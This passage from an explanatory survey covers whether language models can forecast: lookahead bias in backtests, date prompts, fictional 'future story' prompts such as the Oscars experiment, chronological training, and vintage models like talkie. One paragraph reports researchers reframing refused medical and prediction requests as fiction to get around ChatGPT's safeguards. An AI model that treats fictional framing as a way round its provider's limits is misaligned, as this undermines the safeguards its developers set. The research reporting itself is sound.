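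A model could also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to leaks, such as treating 2030 as science fiction. To check this, the researchers gave the models a ban starting in August 2025 and varied the date of the forecast up to 2035. The forecasts shifted with the date, but in most cases much less than they did between the real and fake dates. Lookahead bias is therefore the most likely explanation for the large gaps, though not for every small one.

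### Why "use nothing after this date" doesn't work

An instruction adds text to the prompt but doesn't remove anything the model has learned. Much of the training text has no clear date, so a model may not be able to separate what people knew in 2018 from what they learned later. A stated date can also change one part of a model's behaviour but not another, as van Adrichem and colleagues found with verb tenses.

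*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on three kinds of knowledge. For plain facts, such as who is president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. For words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok", they moved towards the older meaning about 70% of the time. The rate was only 19.2% for the kind of forgetting that a forecasting test needs most, where the answer depends on a later event that the question doesn't mention. For example, a model answering as if it were 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 hadn't happened yet.

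The effect on forecasts is similar. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models about 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models did much better on questions resolved during their training period than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, possibly because big political events get so much coverage.

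Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain why the models did worse on the later set, since Metaculus users scored about the same on both (0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, where lower is better). The models also got worse at different times, each after its own cutoff. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which had an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both models.

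Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell a forecast from a memory. Under the instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning written by models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier scale. Reasoning did seem to help in Gao and colleagues' test, where DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave the older answer to about 70% of the questions like the Olympics one. For those questions, though, a model can work out from the four-year cycle what people expected in 2018. Most forecasting questions have no such standard answer, so the model would have to work out what probability it would have given if it had never read the outcome.

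Better prompts can help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that models stayed within a cutoff more reliably when asked to recall relevant knowledge before answering, with the largest gains on questions like the Olympics one. Removing names and dates from the prompt is less promising. When Sarkar and Vafa deleted company names from earnings calls, GPT-4 still identified 70% of the companies.

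### Knowledge and forecasting skill

If memory inflates scores before the cutoff, scores should fall as events move beyond the training text. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) tested this with 31,510 questions that a language model wrote from daily news, covering events from January 2020 to December 2024. The question set is called Daily Oracle. On average, accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true/false questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions with four options. For GPT-4, whose knowledge ended in April 2023, multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4% a year before the cutoff and 19% a year after it.

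The decline began before the cutoffs, so the difference between remembering and forecasting can't fully explain it. Training data probably includes less about events just before the cutoff, because later books and articles about them hadn't been written yet. Crane and colleagues similarly found that, for most of their statistics, Claude's errors roughly doubled in the year before its cutoff.

Dai and colleagues then supplied five news articles with each question, some published as late as the day before the event. Newer articles often raised accuracy, but the decline remained. For most models, it remained even when they received the article containing the answer, although accuracy then reached around 90%. The decline in that test has nothing to do with forecasting, since the models only had to read. Dai and colleagues attribute it to outdated representations of language and the world inside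 the models. Refusals also lower the reported accuracy, because they count as wrong answers. Mixtral-8x7B refused so often that it scored 36% on true/false questions in 2024, well below chance.

The questions themselves are a weakness. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of them are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They also found that weak classifiers could get over 80% of the true/false questions right by exploiting shortcuts in them. This is the reporting factor again, because news articles mostly describe things that happened, and questions made from them have the same slant.

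Daily Oracle therefore shows that these models' accuracy depends heavily on what they know, but it doesn't measure their forecasting skill separately. After its cutoff, a model doesn't know the outcome, and a forecaster shouldn't, but it also lacks the recent background that any forecaster would have had that day. ForecastGym shows how much this background matters. On questions that opened after the models' release, none of the models beat a constant forecast of 50% without search results, and all of them improved with them.

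### What a sound test needs

The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. The answers can't leak, but researchers have to wait for them. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses a regularly updated set of 1,000 such questions. A later section reports scores from live tests of this kind.

A backtest is faster, but it needs a strict cutoff and a frozen store of news. Paleka and colleagues recommend assuming that a model's knowledge could extend up to its release date, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after its stated cutoff. They would also use only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test, which would exclude the one about the Queen. Sarkar and Vafa prefer to use models trained only on old text, which a later section covers.

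For questions about the news that had already resolved, *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) uses web pages saved offline. A second edition, described in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents, enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) releases stored articles to the model day by day and blocks access to the web.

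Saved pages don't show how a search engine would have ranked them at the time. ForecastGym avoids this problem by recording complete search results every two days while the questions are open. But a model can't look for anything the original searches missed, and in the cases where models did much worse than the market, missing information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading.

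Frozen tests also go out of date as models' knowledge cutoffs advance. *Bench to the Future* came out in June 2025, so a Claude model with knowledge up to June 2026 could have read about every outcome in it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) generates new questions for whatever forecast date researchers choose, so they can pick a date after each new model's cutoff.

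## Do stories set in the future give better forecasts?

Most of the future-dated prompts so far looked like news, but a prompt can also be openly fictional, such as a scene set next year in which the characters already know what happened. In the best-known experiment with such scenes, they produced far more correct answers than direct questions did. This is surprising because openly fictional prompts seem likely to make the model write from a counterfactual present, as an author of today who is making things up.

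Two economists, Pham and Cunningham, ran the experiment in spring 2023 and published it as *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024). The first version had a bolder title, *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*. They had noticed that ChatGPT would sometimes refuse a direct request but grant it when it was worded differently. When they described a headache and blood in the urine and asked what was wrong, ChatGPT-4 told them to see a doctor. When they asked for a scene in the style of Tennessee Williams in which a patient describes similar symptoms, the doctor listed possible causes, from a urinary infection to cancer. They suspected that OpenAI also discouraged its models from making predictions, and that fiction might get around this.

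### The Oscars experiment

ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 both had a stated cutoff of September 2021, so Pham and Cunningham asked them about 2022. Two research assistants each entered every prompt 50 times from separate accounts, for a total of 100 trials per prompt.

The direct prompt for the 2022 Oscars contained a list of the nominees, the question "which nominee do you think is most likely to win", and an instruction to consider the buzz around them and the patterns of previous years. The story prompt began "Write a scene in which a family is watching the 2022 academy awards". In the scene, a presenter reads out the same nominees and announces the winner. The table shows how often each model named the actual winner.

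| Award and winner | ChatGPT-3.5, direct | ChatGPT-3.5, story | ChatGPT-4, direct | ChatGPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Actor (Will Smith) | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
| Picture (CODA) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

A random guess would be right 20% of the time for the acting awards and 10% for best picture, which had ten nominees. ChatGPT-4's stories beat this on every award. ChatGPT-3.5's stories were sometimes just as consistent but wrong. They gave the supporting actor award to J. K. Simmons 83% of the time and the best actress award to Olivia Colman 69%.

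### How much of the gap comes from refusals

A direct prompt could miss because the model named the wrong person or because it named nobody. The hit rate combines the two:

hit rate = share of answers that name one nominee × share of those that are right

For best actor, ChatGPT-3.5 made no prediction in 28% of the direct trials and listed several nominees in 55%. In the other 17%, it always named Will Smith, the correct answer, so better judgement can't explain the 80% it scored with the story prompt. ChatGPT-4 named a single actor in only 26 of its 100 direct trials, and 19 of those answers were right.

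For best actress, however, refusals can't explain the whole gap between direct questions and stories. When asked directly, ChatGPT-4 named a single actress in about 60 trials and was right in 13 of them, or 22%, which is close to chance. Its stories were right 42% of the time.

Another way to set refusals aside is to count the name a model gave most often as its single forecast. By that count, ChatGPT-4's stories got all four acting awards right, and its direct answers got at least two. A difference of one or two awards is much less impressive than a jump from 25% to 100%. Asking the same question 100 times shows how consistent the model is, but it still tests only one forecast, and all five questions here concern the same ceremony.

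A good forecaster asked directly for the likeliest winner would give the same name every time. A story only needs a plausible winner, so if the stories sampled possible futures in proportion to their chances, someone with a 60% chance of winning would win in about 60 stories out of 100. Strangely, ChatGPT-4 did the reverse. Its direct answers varied, but in three of its five sets of stories, nearly every story had the same winner. These stories resemble the columnists in the earlier example, who all name the likelier winner. Will Smith winning in 97% of the stories doesn't mean that the model's probability for him was 97%.

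### Could ChatGPT-4 have known the winners?

To check for lookahead bias, Pham and Cunningham asked about things they thought no one could predict from text up to September 2021. These were the last four teams and the winner of the 2022 college basketball tournament, winning lottery numbers, and the highest-grossing films of January to April 2022. Both models failed on all of them, with direct prompts and with stories.

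These failures make it unlikely that the models had general access to the events of 2022, but a few facts could still have leaked into their training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the vast majority of GPT-4's original training data ends in September 2021, though a footnote mentions "a small amount of more recent data". That data would be more likely to cover the Oscars than a lottery draw.

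The supporting actor award is the most suspicious result. The awards that usually predict the Oscar winners, such as the Golden Globes, all came in early 2022, after the model's stated training cutoff. Without them, it is surprising that the model named Troy Kotsur in all 100 stories, especially since ChatGPT-3.5, with the same stated cutoff, almost never named him. However, Kotsur won for his part in CODA, and a model trained on reports of the ceremony should have named that film as best picture in more than 18% of its stories.

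Both prompts also listed the nominees, which the Academy didn't announce until February 2022, so nobody making a forecast in September 2021 would have had the list. Having it made the task easier, but it doesn't explain the gap between the prompts, since both included it.

Pham and Cunningham repeated the experiment in May 2024. By then, ChatGPT-4's training data ran to December 2023 and included the winners. The model named the best actor every time with both prompts, and the best actress in 93% of direct trials and 100% of stories. Pham and Cunningham take the lower scores of 2023 as a sign that the model was forecasting that year. That inference is reasonable for best actress and best picture, but weak for awards where the stories had already scored 97% or more.

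For best picture, the updated ChatGPT-4 named CODA in only 2% of direct trials but in 100% of stories. The answer was in its training data, but the direct question rarely elicited it, perhaps because the wording implied that the ceremony hadn't happened yet. A large gap between direct answers and stories can therefore appear when the model is only recalling the answer, so the gap in 2023 doesn't prove that the model was forecasting.

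ChatGPT-3.5 gives a cleaner comparison in 2024, because its training data ended in January 2022, two months before the ceremony. The stories made no real difference to its answers. With both prompts, it named the best actor 100% of the time and never named the best picture. It named the best actress 52% of the time with the direct prompt and 53% with the story. These results don't support Pham and Cunningham's conclusion that stories consistently did better than direct prompts.

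### What a fictional Jerome Powell expected

The economic questions show more clearly what the models were predicting when they wrote the stories. When Pham and Cunningham asked directly for US inflation and unemployment rates, both models refused every time. They then tried two kinds of scene. In one, an economist lecturing to undergraduates reads out the rates month by month, starting in September 2021. In the other, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank, does the same in a speech in October 2022.

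They compared the inflation figures with actual inflation and with the University of Michigan's survey of how much households expect prices to rise over the next year. The figures from ChatGPT-4's Powell were closer to the survey than to actual inflation. The survey's number fell within the range of his answers in every month, while actual inflation was an outlier in eight months. His figures were no more accurate one month past the cutoff than eleven months past it. For October 2021, they mostly ran from 2.5% to 6.25%, although the model should have had the figure for August.

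This looks like a prediction of what people would say. The training text contained people's 2021 expectations about inflation. An author inventing Powell's speech that year would have drawn on those expectations, and probably would not have had Powell announce the roughly 9% that inflation reached in June 2022.

The effect of changing the speaker supports this. Powell and the economist are both reading out official statistics, which don't depend on who reads them, so an event forecast should give both characters the same numbers. But the economist's inflation figures were much worse: ChatGPT-4's range included the actual rate in only four months. In the two-factor formula, a new speaker changes the reporting factor and should leave the event forecast alone. (The lecture also had no stated date, so the speaker may not be the only cause.)

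Pham and Cunningham then added to the Powell prompt that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that the US and Europe were leading an embargo of Russian oil and gas. ChatGPT-4's inflation figures became lower and less accurate, although the news should have helped because an embargo tends to push up energy prices. Its unemployment figures also got worse. ChatGPT-3.5's typical inflation figure jumped in March 2022, but its figures for the preceding months were lower than without the news. The invasion can hardly have lowered inflation the previous autumn, but the news of it comes before all the numbers, so it can change the whole speech.

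The match with the survey could also have a simpler explanation. Consumers' expectations stayed near 5% for most of the period, while actual inflation rose from about 5% to 9%. A model that predicted inflation would stay roughly at the last figures available to it would therefore come closer to the survey than to actual inflation, even with no information about what consumers expected.

Direct prompts can produce similarly flat forecasts. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo for inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. The model's longer-range forecasts hardly responded to changes in inflation, though it had tracked inflation well when asked to pretend the date was before its cutoff. So the flat figures in the Powell speeches may have little to do with the fictional setting.

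Still, there is other evidence that a character's views can affect a model's forecasts. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) describes work by the economist Zarifhonarvar, who gave models personas with different political orientations. The models' inflation forecasts then showed a partisan bias like that of survey respondents.

The unemployment forecasts were better. The figures from ChatGPT-4's Powell followed the actual decline over the year, and the true rate fell within their range every month. In the 2024 rerun, when the model's training data included the real statistics, Powell's unemployment figures were right in every trial, but his inflation figures were still wrong. Pham and Cunningham suggest that this is because their prompt didn't specify which measure of inflation to use. This ambiguity also makes the 2023 inflation results harder to interpret.

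### A larger test with film scripts

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared direct prompts with fictional ones on 464 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The questions date from July to December 2024, after the stated cutoffs of the 12 models. For each question, both prompts included the same news article summaries. Each model answered five times, and Lu scored the median.

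With the direct prompt, the model had to start from how often similar events happen, weigh the evidence and give a probability. With the fictional prompt, it had to write a short film script set the day after the question resolves. In the script, the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss whether the event happened and what probability their models had given it.

Lu collected the news for the main set of 334 questions afterwards, using a date filter. For a second set of 130, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened, so it could not include later edits. The table gives Brier scores for half of the models.

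| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, script | Second set, direct | Second set, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

The scripts led to worse forecasts for 11 of the 12 models on the main set and for 10 of the 12 on the second. The exceptions were Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3-235B's small gains are well within the margin of error. DeepSeek-V3 did worse with scripts than it would have by always forecasting 50%.

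On the main set, economics made up a quarter of the questions but about 60% of o3's overall loss in accuracy with the scripts. Its score worsened from 0.135 to 0.294 on economics questions, but only from 0.120 to 0.147 on politics. This would fit the trouble with Powell's inflation figures, but it didn't recur in the second set, where o3's economics score was 0.155 with the direct prompt and 0.156 with the script. Lu notes that the economics questions are often about different ranges of the same statistic. A single wrong number in a story could then spoil several forecasts, which might account for the difference between the sets.

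Lu's scripts differ too much from the 2023 stories for this to count as a failed replication. The Oscars stories had to name one winner from a list, whereas Lu's characters have to state a probability after learning the outcome. Lu also specified in the prompt that the characters' forecasting models are never wrong, because the language model would otherwise sometimes write a script in which the experts had got the forecast wrong. Such a script is quite realistic as a scene about forecasters, but it's a clear case of a model predicting a document when the user wanted a forecast.

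Lu's two prompts also differed in more than the use of fiction. The direct prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the script had to stay under 150 words. The word limit left models that don't reason before they answer, such as GPT-4o, little room to work out a forecast. This can't fully explain why scripts did worse, because o3 reasons first and still did worse with scripts on both sets.

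The scripts didn't make every model more decisive. Both Claude models became very underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. A story may push a model to commit to an outcome when the plot has to include a winner, but a character who only has to state a probability can still give one near 50%.

Lu also compared the direct forecasts with those of ten experts hired by Metaculus, who answered 157 of the questions in the main set. The paper reports that the experts did far better than o3, but its figures don't show that they beat the model. The experts' score of 0.023 is a median, while o3's 0.135 is an average, which a few bad misses can raise much more. The experts' average was 0.157.

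### Do other prompts help?

If a story can improve a forecast, other prompt wordings might too. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. Some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning or for the past frequency of similar events, and one offered the model a tip of up to $100.

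With 37 prompts and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about two would appear significant by chance even if none had any effect, so the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In their main analysis, no prompt significantly improved accuracy. Two made it worse, each raising the Brier score by about 0.03. One had the model update a starting probability step by step using Bayes' rule, and the other had it write five candidate answers and pick the best.

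A simpler analysis, which ignored how results cluster by question and model, did find three gains that remained significant after the correction. The largest was 0.019, from asking the models in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. The researchers then tried 18 longer prompts, many of which combined the more promising ideas, on six models. None produced a gain that remained significant after correction in either analysis.

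None of these prompts was a story set in the future. In the closest one, the model had to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely happened, then that it hadn't, and explain each outcome. This prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.008 in the main analysis, which could easily be chance. In another, the model had to write a dialogue between two characters, one arguing for yes and the other for no. That raised the score by 0.009, which could also be chance. Both prompts make the model consider each outcome, whereas a story about the Oscars ends with one winner.

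### What fiction changes

Fiction most clearly affects whether a model will give a forecast. It helped most where ChatGPT would otherwise refuse or list several names, and this advantage disappears with models that answer directly. For example, GPT-4 Turbo gave Alam and colleagues the kind of inflation forecast that ChatGPT had refused to give a year earlier.

Fiction can also make a model commit to one outcome, but that is useful only if the outcome is right, and it hides how uncertain the forecast should be. The best evidence that fiction improves accuracy is ChatGPT-4's result on a single question, best actress. Lu's results, which cover far more questions and newer models, suggest the opposite. With a current model, asking directly for a probability is probably better than asking for a story.

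No published study seems to have repeated the Oscars experiment for a later ceremony, although it would be easy. Researchers could run both prompts between the nominations and the awards, when no model can have seen the winners. They would need to cover all the categories over several years and count each award once, however many times they ran the prompts.

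## Can training on dated text teach a model to predict later text?

Instead of changing the prompt, developers could train a model to predict text newer than any it has already been trained on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommended two ways to do this in 2023: training on documents in order of date, and labelling each document with its true date and source.

### Training in order of time

If a model trains on documents in order of date, it can't use later texts to predict earlier ones, as it can in ordinary training. Each training example is then a small forecast, so a question about the near future resembles what the model was trained to do.

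The weakness of training on text in date order is that it mostly teaches a model to predict the very near future. *DatedGPT* (2026), which describes a family of models with yearly cutoffs, reports 25,000 training steps for about 100 billion tokens. If those tokens were a single year's text in strict date order, each step would cover about 21 minutes. A model that has just trained on the previous half-hour's news can predict the next 21 minutes quite well by assuming that little will change. This training would do little to reward it for working out what will happen to a bank in two years.

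Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Leaving gaps between the texts would give the model practice at longer ranges, but with few examples, since ten years of text contain only nine steps from one year to the next. Each step might include a million articles, but they all describe the same year, so a model that failed to foresee the pandemic would do badly on thousands of articles from 2020 because of one missed forecast. Hubinger and colleagues think people could probably build on a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead to reach much longer ranges. But if they chained its predictions together, errors could accumulate, because each prediction after the first would start from text the model had made up.

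Researchers have trained models in this way, mostly to avoid lookahead bias. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) started with text up to December 1999 and then continued training on later text in order, which produced a series of models with successive cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested for leaks by giving models a list of US presidents, with the years they took office, and having them fill in the next name. Three ordinary models, included for comparison, got 12 of 13 names right before their cutoffs and none of five after them. OpenAI's GPT-2 gave "George W." for both the 2020 and 2024 elections, although George W. Bush had already served the two terms that the constitution allows. These five answers don't look like forecasts, though five answers from small models are weak evidence.

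### Labelling texts with dates

Date labels address a different problem, which is that a model can mistake an unlabelled future date for something a present-day writer made up. In an early test, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues put a label such as "year: 2014" in front of sentences from news articles (*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, 2022). They trained T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, on articles from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on articles from 2019 and 2020.

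The results are in perplexity, which is calculated from the log loss. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely options. Labels helped a little with text from after the training period. On these later articles, the model with labels had a perplexity of 13.58, compared with 14.37 for a model with the same training articles but no labels.

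Dhingra and colleagues also tested their models on facts that change over time, with sentences such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___". None of the models, including the labelled one, predicted a fact that changed after 2018. The labelled model did better on 2019 and 2020 only because it was more likely to carry forward facts that had stayed the same.

A smaller test went as far as 2029. It used 86 sentences about the future, such as where the Space Needle or the NBA All-Star Game would be in a given year. The labelled model became less certain as the year got later, especially about things that move every year. For things that rarely or never move, its uncertainty stayed roughly constant until 2022 and then began to rise, even though a location like the Space Needle's is unlikely to change. A date label can therefore still affect how certain a model is a few years past its training data.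 The test measured only whether the model became less certain when it should, and the researchers didn't expect correct answers.

Labels may also make a model worse at some tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but about as good with a long one. If the same holds for real text, a labelled model could be particularly bad at interpreting a single headline when the user leaves out the label.

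A more recent model, TLM-1, learns text and dates together. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, trained it on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. Each text began with a label for its year. They hid this label 90% of the time, so the model had to work out the year from the text. It also had to fill in missing words. By the end of training, it predicted the right year 70% of the time.

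TLM-1 had learned when each president served, but its direct predictions obscured this because they also reflected how common each name was overall. It filled the blank in "President ___ made a speech today" with "Obama" whatever year the label gave. Duderstadt and Helm recovered each president's term by taking the four most likely names, treating them as equally likely to begin with, and comparing how strongly each was associated with a given year.

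The model represents each year as a list of numbers. All 30 lists were identical at the start, and nothing in the training indicated that 1995 comes before 1996. After training, the lists lay along a curve in almost perfect date order. Duderstadt and Helm suggest that someone could extend this curve past 2019 to predict the language of later years, but they didn't test it. The order doesn't by itself show that this would work, because neighbouring years share topics and vocabulary, and a model that only learned which years resemble each other could end up with the same curve. Even if the extension worked, it might only continue trends. In TLM-1's predictions for "I am generally ___ about the future", for example, "concerned" became more likely between 1990 and 2019 and "happy" less likely. Extending that trend could predict the mood of text from 2025 without predicting any of that year's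 events.

### Predicting next year's research papers

In *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, Li and Flanigan (2024) explicitly set out to predict later documents. Their task is to assign a probability to each word of a document from a given year, using the words before it and all documents from previous years. They trained models on 37,816 abstracts of language processing papers from 2003 to 2019, tuned them on 5,919 from 2020, and tested them on 5,529 from 2021.

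A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Li and Flanigan added a correction to GPT-2's scores, which raises words on the rise and lowers those going out of fashion. For instance, the word "neural" became popular after 2013, and "pretrain" took off after 2018. They tried three versions:

- The frequency version used a small neural network to predict the correction from how often each word had appeared in recent years.
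- The contextual version replaced the word counts with a summary of how papers had used each word, year by year.
- The doubly contextual version also took account of the sentence so far, so that it could decide when a fashionable word fitted.

The table gives perplexities on the 2021 papers. Content words exclude words such as "the" and "of".

| Model | All words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| No dates, trained on all years | 22.76 | 102.03 |
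| No dates, trained on the last three years | 21.06 | 92.06 |
| Correction taken directly from last year's word counts | 21.23 | 88.38 |
| Frequency version | 20.20 | 87.68 |
| Contextual version | 23.21 | 102.11 |
| Doubly contextual version | 19.81 | 82.43 |

The doubly contextual version did best, but much of its advantage over the first model came from being up to date. Dropping the older papers alone achieved about half of the gain. Using the previous year's word counts lowered the perplexity of content words to 88.38, and predicting the trend in those counts lowered it only slightly further, to 87.68. The contextual version did no better than a model without dates because it predicted fashionable terms in the wrong places.

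Researchers in the field also rated 100 generated summaries from each model without knowing which model wrote them. They judged whether the topic, problem and method were clear, and whether each was new, meaning close to recent research. The best model met 63% of the criteria, compared with 46% for the model trained on all years without dates. Its methods were rated new half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for the other model. But one of its sample summaries proposes clustering words with "word embeddings", which was not a new idea in 2021.

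This is purely document prediction, but the documents are part of what a forecaster might want to predict. If more papers contain "pretrain", more researchers are probably working on pretraining. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can predict single events or which methods will work. A correction based on word trends would also work poorly in the bank example. If newspapers had used the word "collapse" more each year, the model would raise the word's probability in articles about every bank, including sound ones. Li and Flanigan caution that no one can predict all future text, because it contains random events, new names and chance discoveries.

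### How surprising is the future to a model from 1930?

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. The term comes from the AI researcher Owain Evans, whose talk *Vintage Large Language Models* proposed training a model on text up to 2019 and testing its forecasts up to 2024. Such a model would have no information about the COVID-19 pandemic, so researchers could give it early news of the outbreak and see whether it predicted what came next.

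In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, then the largest such model (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. To test how well it anticipates the future, they measured its surprisal at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day".

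The surprisal of a token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ p

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Surprisal is the log loss in different units. Levine and colleagues added up the surprisal over each description and divided the total by the description's length in bytes, which is roughly the number of characters. They averaged the results by decade.

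Surprisal rose after the 1930 cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Levine and colleagues describe this only as an early attempt and plan better tests. It could also be read as foresight that fades with distance, since the 1960s were less like what the model had read about than the 1930s were. *The Archive is Not a Toy*, a critique on the historians' website Active History, objects that the announcement doesn't give researchers enough to reproduce the experiment. That seems fair, since the announcement presents the result as a chart without the underlying data.

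Leaks also make the chart harder to interpret. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his laws. It also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably from misdated documents or later introductions to old books. These leaks would lower its surprisal for the 1930s and 1940s, which could make the rise appear later than it should.

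Talkie's written predictions look less like forecasts. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie wrote that Europe would have a billion inhabitants in 2026, with railways across the continent and steamships linking London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days. A forecaster in 1930 would hardly have expected slower ships a century later, but a Victorian author might have predicted a ten-day crossing, and much of talkie's training text is that old.

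When asked about a second world war, talkie answered that one was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe and named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Many writers of the time had the same worry, so the warning is weak evidence of foresight, even though Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. The model called a second war unlikely even though facts about the Second World War had leaked into its training data. This suggests it was continuing the text as someone in 1930 would, which is what its training rewards.

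### A second vintage model, and a test of period writing

TypewriterLM, from June 2026, has an earlier cutoff and a more careful check for leaks. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues describe it in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained it on books, court records and parliamentary debates from 1700 to 1913. They then collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured the surprisal of each description. For TypewriterLM, talkie and another vintage model, surprisal began to rise shortly before or after the model's cutoff and reached a higher level for later events. For a modern model from Meta, whose training data probably covered all of the events, surprisal stayed flat or fell slightly.

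Foresight can't explain a rise in surprisal that begins before the cutoff. A better explanation is that training data contains little text about the last years before a cutoff, which probably also lowered models' accuracy on Daily Oracle. Surprisal therefore seems to depend heavily on how much text about the subject a model was trained on.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. No version of TypewriterLM got more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff right, or about one in 1,168. When the year didn't have to be right, the highest figure was 0.6%. These leaks are small, but that version got only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff right, so it may contain leaked facts that it can't recall. The researchers traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to book series that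 libraries had catalogued under the year the series began.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write as people did between 1831 and 1930. Their 866 questions include filling in missing phrases and producing what a certain kind of author might have written in a given year. They used likelihood scoring, which measures whether a model gives the real period answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic ones, and free writing, in which the model writes its own answer and another model judges whether it fits.

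When models were scored by which answer they gave the highest probability, talkie came first. It picked the right answer to 39.5% of the fill-in questions, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same design trained on modern web text. Its chat version fell far behind at writing longer passages, scoring 32.9 out of 100 compared with 71.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Even on the fill-in questions, talkie's base version got only 1.5% right when it had to write the answer itself. A model can therefore give a good answer a high probability without being able to produce it, which is another reason not to treat talkie's essay about 2026 as its best forecast.

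### Why low surprisal isn't a forecast

If people would write a certain description only after the event had happened, its surprisal has two parts:

surprisal of the description = surprisal of the event + surprisal of the wording, given the event

This is the two-factor formula with logarithms, and the wording usually makes up nearly all of the total. Suppose a description has 100 characters and a surprisal of 1.5 bits per byte, or 150 bits altogether. The event accounts for 6.6 of those bits if the model gives it a 1% chance, and 1 bit if the model gives it a 50% chance. The difference is 5.6 bits, or less than 0.06 bits per byte, and one unfamiliar name could easily add more than that.

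A description of a satellite launch may have a high surprise score under talkie because it contains the word "satellite", whether or not the launch succeeds. The score may be low for a description of a new railway bridge opening in 1965, because old newspapers often mention bridges. So the rise in surprise in the 1950s and 1960s could reflect new technology, new countries and new names as much as events that were hard to foresee.

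The style of a test's text also affects how well a model scores. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues took a common test in which a model picks the likeliest ending to an everyday scene, and had another model rewrite the scenes in old-fashioned prose. This raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36% to 40% but lowered that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66% to 54%. In Chronologic, some modern models did worse than random guessing because they gave wrong answers in modern prose a higher probability than real answers in the prose of the period.

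*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' probabilities don't reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones. A model can give a word a high probability because it fits the sentence's topic, even when it makes the sentence absurd.

### Comparing what happened with what didn't

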